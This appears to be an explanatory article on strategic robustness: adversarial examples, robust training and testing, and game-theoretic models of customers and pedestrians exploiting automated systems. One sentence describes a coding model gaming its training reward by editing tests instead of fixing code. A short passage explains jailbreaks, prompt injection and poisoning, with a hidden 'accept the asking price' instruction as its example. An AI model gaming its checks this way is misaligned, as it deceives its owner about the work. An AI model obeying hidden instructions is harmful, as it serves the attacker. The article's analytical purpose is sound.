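# Strategic robustness: how well AI systems withstand gaming and manipulation by people with their own interests

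## Adversarial examples and the basics of games

Shops, banks and employers use trained AI systems to decide whether to refund a purchase, grant a loan or shortlist an applicant. The people affected by these decisions can see how the system behaves, and some change what they do to get a better result. Two bodies of research help explain what happens next. Machine-learning researchers study adversarial examples, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that cause a model to make errors. Game theorists study what people do when each person's result depends on the choices of the others.

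An online crockery shop can illustrate both adversarial examples and the basics of games. The shop refunds customers whose goods arrive damaged. A customer sends a photograph of the item, and a classifier labels it "intact", "chipped" or "broken".

### Small changes that flip a label

An image classifier receives a photograph as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. It computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The numbers that determine how it turns pixels into scores are called its parameters. Training starts with arbitrary parameter values and uses many labelled photographs to adjust them in whatever direction lowers a measure of error called the loss.

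A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail on almost identical ones. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a picture of a panda and worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value slightly would increase the classifier's loss. They then moved each value by 0.007 in that direction, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file records. The classifier had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images. The two pictures look the same to a person. The altered one is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly, usually within a fixed limit, so that a model makes a mistake.

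Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Moving one input by a small amount ε changes the sum by ε times that input's weight, which is very little. Moving all n inputs by ε, each in the direction that raises the sum, changes it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph 224 pixels square holds 150,528 numbers. With ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5, although no single number has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size has little effect because the changes mostly cancel. Neural networks are not plain weighted sums, but designers build them from parts that behave much like weighted sums, since such parts are easier to train, and the same method works on them.

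An attack is untargeted if the attacker wants any wrong label and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. These are the usual terms, and Vorobeychik uses them in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*. For example, a customer carries out a targeted attack if she adjusts her photograph of an intact bowl until the shop's classifier outputs "broken".

### Training against the worst change

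The standard defence is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label and θ is the classifier's parameters. L is the loss, which is high when the classifier does badly. The change to the photograph is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, typically all those that change no pixel value by more than ε. The inner "max" is the highest loss that a permitted change to this photograph can cause, given these parameters. E averages that loss over 𝒟, the distribution of photographs and labels that the classifier will meet, which for the shop is the pictures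 its customers send. The outer "min" means finding the parameters that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

In practice, the trainer alternates between the two problems. The attack program changes the photograph in several small steps that raise the loss, and pulls it back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The training program then updates the parameters on the altered photographs as if they were ordinary data.

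Mądry and colleagues tested this training method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Their network labelled 87.3% of untouched test photographs correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on untouched photographs, so the protection lowered accuracy when nobody attacked. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every photograph the same label.

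### How researchers test the result

Adversarial robustness is a model's accuracy when each input is changed in the worst way that a stated limit allows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, measures it as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change.

Testers can't try every possible change to a photograph, and calculating a model's robustness exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so they run attacks and count the photographs that the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a better attack might cause more errors. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the photographs that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify. Three of the attacks use the model's internals, and the fourth uses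 only its outputs.

The choice of attack affects how robust a model appears. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. One model scored 69.6% on untouched images, 48.4% under a 100-step PGD attack, and 42.4% under AutoAttack. A tester who used only PGD would have overstated the model's robustness by six points.

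*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules to prevent such errors. A tester should state what the attacker wants, can change and knows, and should normally assume that the attacker knows the defence in full. Existing attacks are not enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences. The tester has to build an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. Many early defences only hid the information that standard attacks rely on, and they failed as soon as someone designed an attack specifically for them.

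Robustness scores have risen a good deal since 2017, but robustly trained models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on untouched photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robustly trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 93.6% on untouched photographs, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, with the attacker held to the same limit of 8 brightness levels.

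Both the training formula and the test describe a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The trainer wants only to reduce errors, and the attacker wants only to increase them. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) point out that this is a strong assumption about the attacker, who must benefit equally from every wrong label.

Adversarial training also fits the zero-sum model less closely in practice than in theory. Training programs cannot directly minimise the number of errors, because it changes in whole-number jumps, so they minimise a smooth loss instead. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker who maximises this loss can miss real errors. For example, one change to an input might leave a classifier almost evenly split among 100 labels, with the correct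 label barely ahead. The loss is about 4.6, but the answer is still right. Another change might leave it almost evenly split between the correct label and one wrong label, with the wrong one barely ahead. The loss is then only about 0.7, but the answer is wrong. An attacker who looks only at the loss picks the first change, which is harmless. The paper proposes giving the attacker and the trainer different quantities to optimise, although the underlying contest over errors remains zero-sum.

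### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game, in the theorist's sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Back at the crockery shop, a customer's bowl has arrived with a chip. She can claim fairly, for a partial refund, or overstate the damage and ask for 40 dollars more than she is due. The shop can pay at once or have an employee check the claim first, which costs 10 dollars. If a check exposes an overstated claim, the shop pays only the fair amount and closes her account. That costs her the equivalent of 40 dollars and earns the shop nothing. Counting from a fair claim that the shop pays at once, the payoffs in dollars are:

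| | Customer claims fairly | Customer overstates |
|---|---|---|
| Shop pays at once | shop 0, customer 0 | shop −40, customer +40 |
| Shop checks first | shop −10, customer 0 | shop −10, customer −40 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the shop always pays at once, the customer's best response is to overstate. If customers overstate, the shop's best response is to check, and once it checks, customers do better to claim fairly. But then the shop wastes 10 dollars on each check, so it does better to stop checking, and customers do better to overstate again.

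An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each choice is a best response to the others. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, but there is one if the players can randomise, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. If the shop checks half of all claims, overstating wins the customer 40 dollars half the time and loses 40 the other half, so the customer has no reason to prefer overstating or being honest. If customers overstate a quarter of the time, paying at once costs the shop a quarter of 40 dollars, or 10 on average. A check costs the same, so the shop has no reason to change either. In this equilibrium the shop loses an average of 10 dollars per claim.

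The refund game is non-zero-sum, meaning that the two sides' payoffs do not add up to the same total in every cell. When the claim is fair, skipping the check saves the shop 10 dollars and costs the customer nothing. Closing her account hurts her and brings the shop no money. The two sides in a non-zero-sum game usually have some interests in common and some opposed.

Whether a game is zero-sum affects whether it matters who moves first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who can randomise can do equally well whether or not the opponent knows the probabilities in advance. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who announces "rock" will lose, because the opponent will play paper. How much more an opponent can gain in this way than against optimal play is a measure of the player's exploitability.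 Announcing that one will play each move with probability one third neither helps nor hurts, but in a non-zero-sum game an announcement can help a lot.

### Games in which one side commits first

Economists call a game in which one player (the leader) commits and the other (the follower) then responds a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed firms that set their output one after the other. If the shop in the refund game announces that it will check 51% of claims at random, and keeps to that, a customer who overstates loses 80 cents on average, so she claims fairly. The shop then loses nothing to false claims and spends 5.10 dollars per claim on checks, which is about half what it lost in total when the two sides chose at the same time. Always checking would cost it 10 dollars per claim, and never checking would cost it 40.

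At exactly 50% the customer is indifferent. Theorists commonly assume that she then does what is best for the leader, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) calls this the most widely used solution for such games. Conitzer explains that, under this assumption, a leader who commits to the best available mix never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and may do much better. In his example, the leader earns 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a single action and almost 2.5 by committing to a mix.

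The shop's commitment has to be binding, and customers have to be able to see it. Once a customer has made a fair claim, the shop would save 10 dollars by skipping the check, and customers who expect it to do so will overstate their claims. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the same problem for inspectors in general, who become leaders by announcing an inspection strategy and committing to it.

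Deploying a model usually makes its owner the leader, whether or not the owner intended it. The rule is binding until somebody changes it, because the software applies it to every claim. Customers can learn about the rule by reading the posted terms, comparing notes, or sending in a few claims to see which ones the shop pays. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this order of play, in which one player publishes a classifier and the other sees it and picks a best response. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the set-up in the same terms. The formula for robust training has this order too, since the attacker picks δ after the trainer has fixed θ.

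The order of moves can reverse, and *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) ties it to how often each side updates. A shop that revises its rule once a year leads, because customers have months to learn it. If the shop retrains its model every night on the day's claims, while customers change their habits slowly, it is closer to a follower.

Customers also don't see the rule perfectly. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers who observe only a limited number of the leader's moves, and finds that the commitment that would be best under perfect observation can then be far from the best. In the refund game, suppose each customer learns how the shop handled ten past claims, takes the share it checked as the true rate, and overstates if that share is below half. At a true rate of 51%, about 35% of customers see four checks or fewer. They overstate,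 roughly half of them get away with it, and the shop's average loss rises from 5.10 dollars per claim to about 12, more than it lost in the equilibrium without commitment. If the shop checks 70% of claims instead, fewer than 5% of customers get the wrong impression, and the loss falls to about 7.60 dollars.

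## What strategic robustness means

Strategic robustness is how little a system's owner loses, relative to a stated benchmark, when strategic opponents act in the way that serves them best. The owner is the person or organisation whose interests the system should serve. A strategic opponent is anyone who acts towards the system to serve their own interests, whether or not they wish it harm. For example, two crockery shops may use the same classifier and read every photograph equally well, but differ in strategic robustness because one checks more refund claims. A shop that never checks claims loses 40 dollars per claim once customers know this, while one that checks 51% of them loses 5.10 dollars per claim.

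Strategic robustness does not yet have a settled meaning. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses the term to mean that a model's choices stay stable when a game is reworded without changing its payoffs, for example when it is presented as a business meeting in one prompt and a friendly compromise in another. The paper separates this from strategic competence, since a model's choices can be stable simply because it ignores the game. For example, a refund agent that immediately pays every claim, however the customer words it, would be perfectly stable but would still lose 40 dollars each time.

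### The owner's loss as a formula

To measure the owner's loss, one has to specify the system's policy, the opponents and their payoffs, the moves open to them, how much money or effort those moves take, and the benchmark.

$$\text{loss}(\pi)=B-\mathbb{E}_t\big[U_t(\pi,m_t^*)\big],\qquad m_t^*\in\arg\max_{m\in M_t}\big[V_t(\pi,m)-C_t(m)\big]$$

The right-hand half describes an opponent, t, who faces the policy π. M is the set of moves available to them. V is what they can expect to get from a move m against this policy, and C is what they give up to make it. Their best response, m*, is the move that gives them the largest net gain. In the left-hand half, U is the owner's payoff when the opponent makes that move, and E averages it over all the opponents the system meets. B is the benchmark, the payoff the owner could have hoped for. A system is more robust when the loss is smaller.

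Researchers in two fields set up the problem in much the same way. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys work on people who change their data to get better decisions. In this work, each person maximises the value of the decision minus the cost of the change, and the decision-maker tries to keep errors low on the changed data. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents against an opponent in bargaining, auctions and similar games. A search program optimises the opponent for the opponent's own expected profit while the agent's policy stays fixed.

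The policy includes more than the trained model. For the shop, it also includes the share of claims that staff check and what happens to a customer they catch. The opponents can also differ, and many customers would never overstate a claim. Podimata notes that most of the research assumes everyone responds strategically, and nearly all of it assumes they respond optimally. Honest people can also have reason to respond strategically. An applicant who deserves a loan may polish her application if she knows the rule would otherwise turn her down.

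An analysis can easily leave moves out of the move set. In the refund game, a customer caught overstating her claim loses an account worth 40 dollars to her. If she can open another one for free, she gains 19.60 dollars on average by overstating under the same 51% rule, and the shop's average loss rises from 5.10 dollars per claim to 24.70. If she has to pay for a new account, for example by buying a new phone number and bank card, overstating stops being profitable once the cost passes about 38 dollars. Wang and colleagues avoid this oversight by using small games whose rules list every move. On each turn a player may send any message, take one of the permitted actions, such as making an offer, or do both. The game ends when the players agree, one of them walks away, or a set number of turns runs out.

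### Choosing the benchmark

The same refund rule can look robust or wasteful depending on the benchmark. The table gives the shop's average cost per claim, in dollars, under four rules and its loss against two benchmarks. The first benchmark is what the same rule would cost if every customer were honest. The second is the cost of the best available rule, which checks half of all claims and costs an average of 5 dollars per claim.

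| Claims checked | Cost with honest customers | Cost once customers respond | Loss against honest customers | Loss against the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 32.50 | 30 | 27.50 |
| 51% | 5.10 | 5.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If we measure robustness by comparing the shop's costs with what they would be if every customer were honest, checking every claim is perfectly robust, because strategic behaviour costs the shop nothing extra. Checking every claim still wastes 5 dollars per claim, but only a comparison with the best rule shows this.

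For systems that make many decisions in sequence, Podimata uses the second kind of benchmark, under the name Stackelberg regret. This is the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule, with people free to respond afresh to that rule. Their response has to be included because their behavior depends on the rule. Claims under the 51% rule were honest because of the checks, so a manager who looked back over a month of them would be wrong to conclude that the shop could have saved 5.10 dollars per claim by never checking.

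Bargaining often has an obvious third benchmark, which is the outcome without a deal. Wang and colleagues set the value of that outcome at zero and measure each side's surplus, or how much better off it is with a deal than without one.

### Three forms of exploitation

Exploitation means profiting, at the owner's expense, from how a system behaves. One form is gaming, which means changing one's data or behaviour to get a better decision without becoming more deserving of it. If the shop pays instant refunds to anyone with ten past orders, a customer can buy ten teaspoons one at a time to qualify. The orders are real, but they don't show that she is a loyal customer. Podimata gives the example of a person who takes out more credit cards to raise a credit score without becoming more creditworthy.

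Manipulation is the use of false or misleading messages or evidence to get a system to make a particular decision. For example, a customer might send a photograph of someone else's broken bowl, or tell a sales agent about a rival offer that does not exist.

People can also profit from a predictable policy without deceiving anyone. Suppose the shop's pricing program cuts the price of unsold crockery by a tenth every Friday, and customers learn to wait until Friday. The program's data is already accurate, so better data would not help.

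Real schemes often mix these forms, as when the buyer of the ten teaspoons goes on to lie about a broken bowl. Telling them apart is still useful because the remedies differ. Checking evidence helps against lies, but it does little about real orders placed for the wrong reason and nothing about customers who wait for Friday.

### Jailbreaks, poisoning and other neighbouring problems

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an email. Both are techniques, whereas strategic robustness concerns how much the system's owner loses, whatever technique is used. A seller who hides "accept the asking price" in a product description is using prompt injection, but she may do as well by bluffing.

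Wang and colleagues argue that most security tests for language-model agents focus on particular attack patterns of this kind, and so can miss what a profit-seeking opponent would find. Their search program keeps any tactic that raises the opponent's profit, whether or not it resembles a known attack. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI agents that trade and make payments, also distinguishes prompt injection, a weakness that comes from running on a language model, from strategic manipulation, which comes from dealing with other agents. One weakness can lead to another, for instance when a hidden instruction triggers an unauthorised trade.

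Data poisoning means planting bad examples in the data a system learns from. It counts as one of an opponent's possible moves whenever the opponent can reach that data and would gain by corrupting it.

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the system. If the shop switches to a clumsier courier, more bowls will break and the classifier may make more mistakes, even though customers haven't changed their behavior. One way to distinguish such changes from strategic ones is to ask whether they would still have happened under a different refund rule.

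A model can also game its own training reward. For example, a coding model might edit the tests instead of fixing the program. The system's own behavior then harms its owner, even if no outsider is involved.

### The car that always yields

The owner of a self-driving car can lose to people who deceive nobody. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) analysed crosswalks as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when they have priority, because the driver may be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian would be hurt far worse in a collision. A cautious self-driving car removes this risk by always stopping. As Millard-Ball explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, people can then "cross with impunity", so long as the car has room to brake.

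A slight doubt about whether a car will yield is enough to hold pedestrians back. In an illustration from *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022), going first is worth 1 to a pedestrian and waiting is worth −1, and stepping out is the better choice only if the car yields with a probability above 99.8%. That threshold implies that a crash is worth about −1,000. On these numbers, pedestrians would wait for a driver who yields 99 times in 100 but walk out in front of a car that always yields.

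Designers deliberately make self-driving cars yield. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out when a car is responsible for a collision. Under its rules, a car must brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance, even if the pedestrian does not have priority.

The evidence that people take advantage of this is uneven. Şahin and colleagues had 36 people deliver pizzas in virtual reality and offered them a small payment as an incentive to cross the street. They jaywalked more often in front of automated cars than human-driven ones, largely because the risk was lower. Traffic rules and enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both.

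Reports from real streets are mostly anecdotes. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes out of turn at stop signs because she knows the robotaxi will stop. Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) describes a video from September in which a man repeatedly runs at a Tesla Cybercab. The car stops each time, and a Jeep gets stuck behind it.

The evidence on whether people take advantage of automated cars is mixed. A survey, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, found pedestrians more cautious towards automated cars than towards ordinary ones in all but one of its scenarios. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* found that aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of a defensive automated car than of a human driver. Moderate and defensive drivers showed no such difference, although moderate drivers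 were more likely to behave aggressively around automated cars. The average loss to an automated car's owner therefore depends a good deal on who else is on the road.

Whether the car has failed depends on the benchmark. Its perception worked, since it detected the pedestrian and stopped. Its safety record may be excellent. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers have, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police. The owner's journeys take longer than they would in a city where pedestrians wait their turn. But stopping may still be the best policy available, because a car can deter pedestrians only by sometimes refusing to stop, and few owners would accept the risk of injuring someone.

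Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a milder threat. When their vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to collide, the vehicle chose at random between full speed and half speed, using probabilities from a game-theoretic model that never makes yielding certain. Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of the contested situations and the vehicle in 43%. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second and carried a passenger who could cut the power. He had to do so three times. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing him on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard, so a guaranteed stop had again invited exploitation. Soni and Fox did not repeat the crossings with a vehicle that always yields, so they could not measure how much time the threat saved.

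At least one owner has decided that its system can be too cautious. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that Waymo has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". A product director told her the company needed this to expand in San Francisco, although he was talking about busy streets in general, not people who exploit the cars.

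Lawmakers could instead change the opponents' payoffs. In Michieli and Badia's *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a cyclist who meets a car that always stops gets a payoff of 20 for riding across and 3 for waiting. They then add a fine of 15 and give the car priority, and in the new equilibrium the cyclist waits and the car goes. The fine alone would not be enough, because it cuts the payoff for riding across to 5, which is still more than 3. The result also depends on their assumption that waiting becomes worth 15 or more once it is the lawful choice.

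People also disagree about whether slower cars are a loss. Millard-Ball suggests that planners could use the opportunity to create streets designed for walking. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes another of his scenarios, in which people keep driving themselves because pedestrians still give way to human drivers. A car company would see slower cars as a loss, especially in that scenario. Strategic robustness counts only the owner's losses, so a city could reasonably prefer a car that scores badly on it.

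### An exam, a bargain and a lie

A student who studies because her teacher has announced an exam is also responding to a known rule. Podimata uses studying as an example of a response that makes someone a better candidate, so the school gains and there is no exploitation. Opinions differ about a student who learns only the topics that always come up. A school that wants broad knowledge loses something, but a teacher who sees the exam as a fair list of what to learn would say the exam worked.

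Wang and colleagues count hard bargaining among the opponent's permitted moves, though a buyer who only bargains well has not lied or disguised anything. In one of their games, two players divide 100 units and each has a private cost of 30. An agent that accepts 25 ends up 5 worse off than if it had walked away, which is a failure by any sensible benchmark. An agent that accepts 35 comes out 5 ahead. That is acceptable if the alternative was no deal, but poor if the owner expected an equal split, which would have left the agent 20 ahead. An owner who replaced a skilled salesperson with the agent will probably judge it against the equal split.

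Finally, suppose a customer lies that an 8-dollar mug arrived broken, and the shop pays. Checking would have cost 10 dollars, so paying was cheaper in that one case. But a known policy of never checking can be expensive, because every customer can then collect 8 dollars on every mug. If a customer caught lying still loses an account worth 40 dollars, checking 17% of these claims is enough to make lying unprofitable, at an average cost of 1.70 dollars per claim. Never checking is cheaper only while fewer than about 21% of claims are false, so a shop with mostly honest customers can be right to pay a few false claims.

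## Does robustness to adversarial examples already cover strategic opponents?

Robustness to adversarial examples does not cover strategic opponents, so the crockery shop can't just run AutoAttack on its classifier and skip every other test. Standard tests look for wrong labels after small changes to an input. Customers can do many other things, some of which cost the shop money even when the classifier labels every photograph correctly. They also change their approach when the shop adds a defence. A good score on the standard test is therefore weak evidence of strategic robustness.

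### What the standard test leaves out

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the work on defences against small changes to inputs. Well over fifty papers used much the same test, in which the attacker gets an ordinary input chosen at random and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small to see, and did not find a convincing one. Goodfellow and his co-authors had originally meant small changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped the solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the solutions had not yet carried over.

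Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video, but viewers will put up with cropped edges or a film of a television screen. A spammer writes each message from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face-recognition camera.

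Gilmer and colleagues attacked a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. It was the best defence of its day, and nobody had broken it within the limit on image changes it was designed for. When Gilmer's team ignored that limit and altered only the background, leaving each digit readable, the network got every image wrong. A simpler attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle and required no knowledge of the network, typically found an error within six tries.

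An opponent may not need the system to produce a wrong label. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could spend weeks designing a subtle sticker, but knocking the sign over is easier. Gilmer and colleagues concede that when attackers have an easier route, studying only wrong labels may miss something important about the system's security. In the crockery shop, a customer can send a photograph of someone else's broken bowl, which the system correctly labels "broken". The buyer of ten teaspoons and the shopper who waits for Friday's price cut don't send a photograph. Similarly, researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs using only legal moves.

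Opponents also respond to defences. Adaptive attacks, which testers design against a finished defence, partly account for this, but they normally keep the same limit on how much an input can be changed. A customer can switch to a different tactic. If the shop's classifier learns to spot doctored photographs, she can claim that the parcel never arrived. The shop may then lose as much as before, even though its classifier scores better on the test.

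Imperfect defences can still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter built to catch deliberate misspellings. It could be fooled, and years later there was still no perfect spam filter, but building the filter made sense because spammers were using misspellings heavily at the time.

### An opponent who gains from every error

One reply is that an adversary who wants any error at all must be at least as dangerous as a customer who wants only a refund. Ehrenberg and colleagues show that this is correct as long as both can make the same changes. Suppose an opponent gets u(y, ŷ) when an item whose correct label is y receives the label ŷ. Given a classifier f and a set S of permitted changes, the opponent picks the change that pays best:

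$$\delta_u\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\,u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Let ℓ be 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then, whatever the opponent wants,

$$\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta_u)\big)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The left side is the error that this opponent causes, and the right side is the error that an adversary could cause. The change the opponent chooses is in S, so the worst change in S does at least as much damage. This is true for each photograph, so it is also true on average. If a classifier labels 60% of photographs correctly under the worst permitted changes, it labels at least 60% correctly against any opponent restricted to those changes.

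The same reasoning applies to any set of moves. If the set contains everything a customer can do, the most harmful move in it harms the shop at least as much as the move she prefers. A different motive alone therefore doesn't make strategic robustness a separate problem. It is separate because the standard test leaves out some moves and misses losses that involve no wrong label.

### The price of assuming the worst

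Motive does affect how much protection costs. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on adversarial examples, with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. The ordinary network labelled 93.1% of untouched photographs correctly and the adversarially trained one 79.8%. They then attacked the second network with opponents who wanted different things:

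- Against an adversary, who gains from any of the nine wrong labels, it scored 45.5%.
- Against opponents with three useful wrong labels for each true label, it scored 58.5% on average.
- Against opponents with only one, it scored 69.9% on average, and between 59.8% and 77.3% depending on which label they wanted.

Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on unmodified photographs by 13.3 percentage points to protect against errors that most of these opponents had no use for. The extra mistakes also help anyone willing to look for them. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. At these error rates, that would take about 5 unrelated photographs on average with the adversarially trained network, compared with 14 or 15 with the ordinary one.

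Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a simple rule. Suppose all errors are equally harmful, every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and a robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. The robust model is then the better choice if the accuracy it gives up is smaller than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

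That rule overstates the benefit of robust models, which still make many errors under attack. On the CIFAR-10 figures, if an ordinary network gets every attacked input wrong, adversarial training breaks even only when about 23% of inputs come from an adversary. The threshold drops to about 3% if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues point out that the difference in harm can be far larger, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help to recover it. They still advise most companies against building robust models, partly because changes elsewhere in the system are often cheaper. For the crockery shop, one such change could be having staff check expensive claims.

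### Training against likelier goals

Ehrenberg and colleagues propose a less demanding kind of protection called strategic training. It works like adversarial training, except that the attack program aims only for labels that would benefit a plausible opponent. If the trainer is unsure what opponents want, the program uses the most damaging goal in a list of plausible ones. If the list includes every possible goal, the method is the same as adversarial training. The researchers use "strategic robustness" to mean accuracy after small changes to an image, which is a much narrower measure than the owner's total loss.

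CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, so the researchers could also test opponents who wanted a photograph mislabelled within its category, such as a dog as a cat, or across categories, such as a dog as a truck. The table gives the percentage of photographs that networks of the same design labelled correctly.

| What the opponent wants | Training | Untouched photographs | Attacked by that opponent | Attacked by an adversary |
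|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known wrong label for each true label | Strategic | 90.6 | 76.6 | 30.2 |
| | Adversarial | 79.8 | 68.6 | 45.5 |
| Any wrong label in the same category | Strategic | 78.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| | Adversarial | 79.8 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| Any wrong label in the other category | Strategic | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| | Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Strategic training helps most when the opponent's exact goal is known. If the opponent has one known target and all errors count equally, adversarial training breaks even when about 16% of inputs are attacks, while strategic training breaks even at about 3%. The benefit nearly disappears when the opponent wants errors that stay within a category, because adversaries mostly cause those errors anyway.

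The method is also slower, taking 144 seconds for one pass through the training data, compared with 85 for adversarial training and 17.5 for ordinary training. The greater risk is guessing the opponent's goal wrongly. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network against opponents who wanted to cross categories, then tested it against an opponent who knew this and stayed within categories. The network labelled 23.8% of photographs correctly, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained network under the same attack. The opposite mistake produced a smaller gap, 48.5% compared with 56.8%.

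A trainer can hedge by using randomly chosen goals some of the time. This reduced both the damage from a wrong guess and the gain from a right one. Even when all the goals were random, the network did worse than an adversarially trained one against the most damaging unexpected opponent.

Past attacks can reveal what opponents want, most clearly when the classifier is weak. When one-target opponents attacked an ordinary network, the wrong labels always matched their goals. On an adversarially trained network, many attacks failed, and the wrong labels matched in only 54.2% of cases. The researchers could still recover every goal from the changes to the pixels, but a shop that receives only the altered photograph would have no original to compare it with.

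### One formula for two problems

A different objection is that the distinction exists mainly because two groups of researchers rarely read each other's work. Vorobeychik argues that nearly all versions of strategic classification, the study of people who change their data to get a better decision, are mathematically identical to adversarial machine learning. A malware author and a college applicant both look for a manageable change that gets them the answer they want. Security researchers usually measure the difficulty of a change by its size, while strategic classification researchers often assign a difficulty to each feature. Vorobeychik attributes this difference to mathematical convenience.

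He is also unconvinced by the argument that applicants differ from adversaries because they are not trying to cause errors. He replies that maximising error was always a stand-in for what real attackers want, and that it has worked well. In any case, adversarial training can use input changes from any source, including a program that has learned to imitate human attackers.

His second reply is sound, and strategic training is a good example of it. His first is weaker. Ehrenberg and colleagues describe a marketplace that grades second-hand goods from photographs, where sellers always want a higher grade. If the classifier has graded a good item too low, a seller who touches up the photograph may correct the mistake. An adversary would never do that, so a test that treats sellers as adversaries will overstate the harm they do.

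Gilmer and colleagues had already asked security researchers to start from a real system and consider everything its attackers can do. A tester who does this, and measures the owner's losses instead of counting wrong labels, is testing strategic robustness, even if they call it something else. Strategic robustness can fairly be called an extension of adversarial robustness. But it raises problems that do not arise when an attacker changes one image at a time, and Vorobeychik himself discusses two of them.

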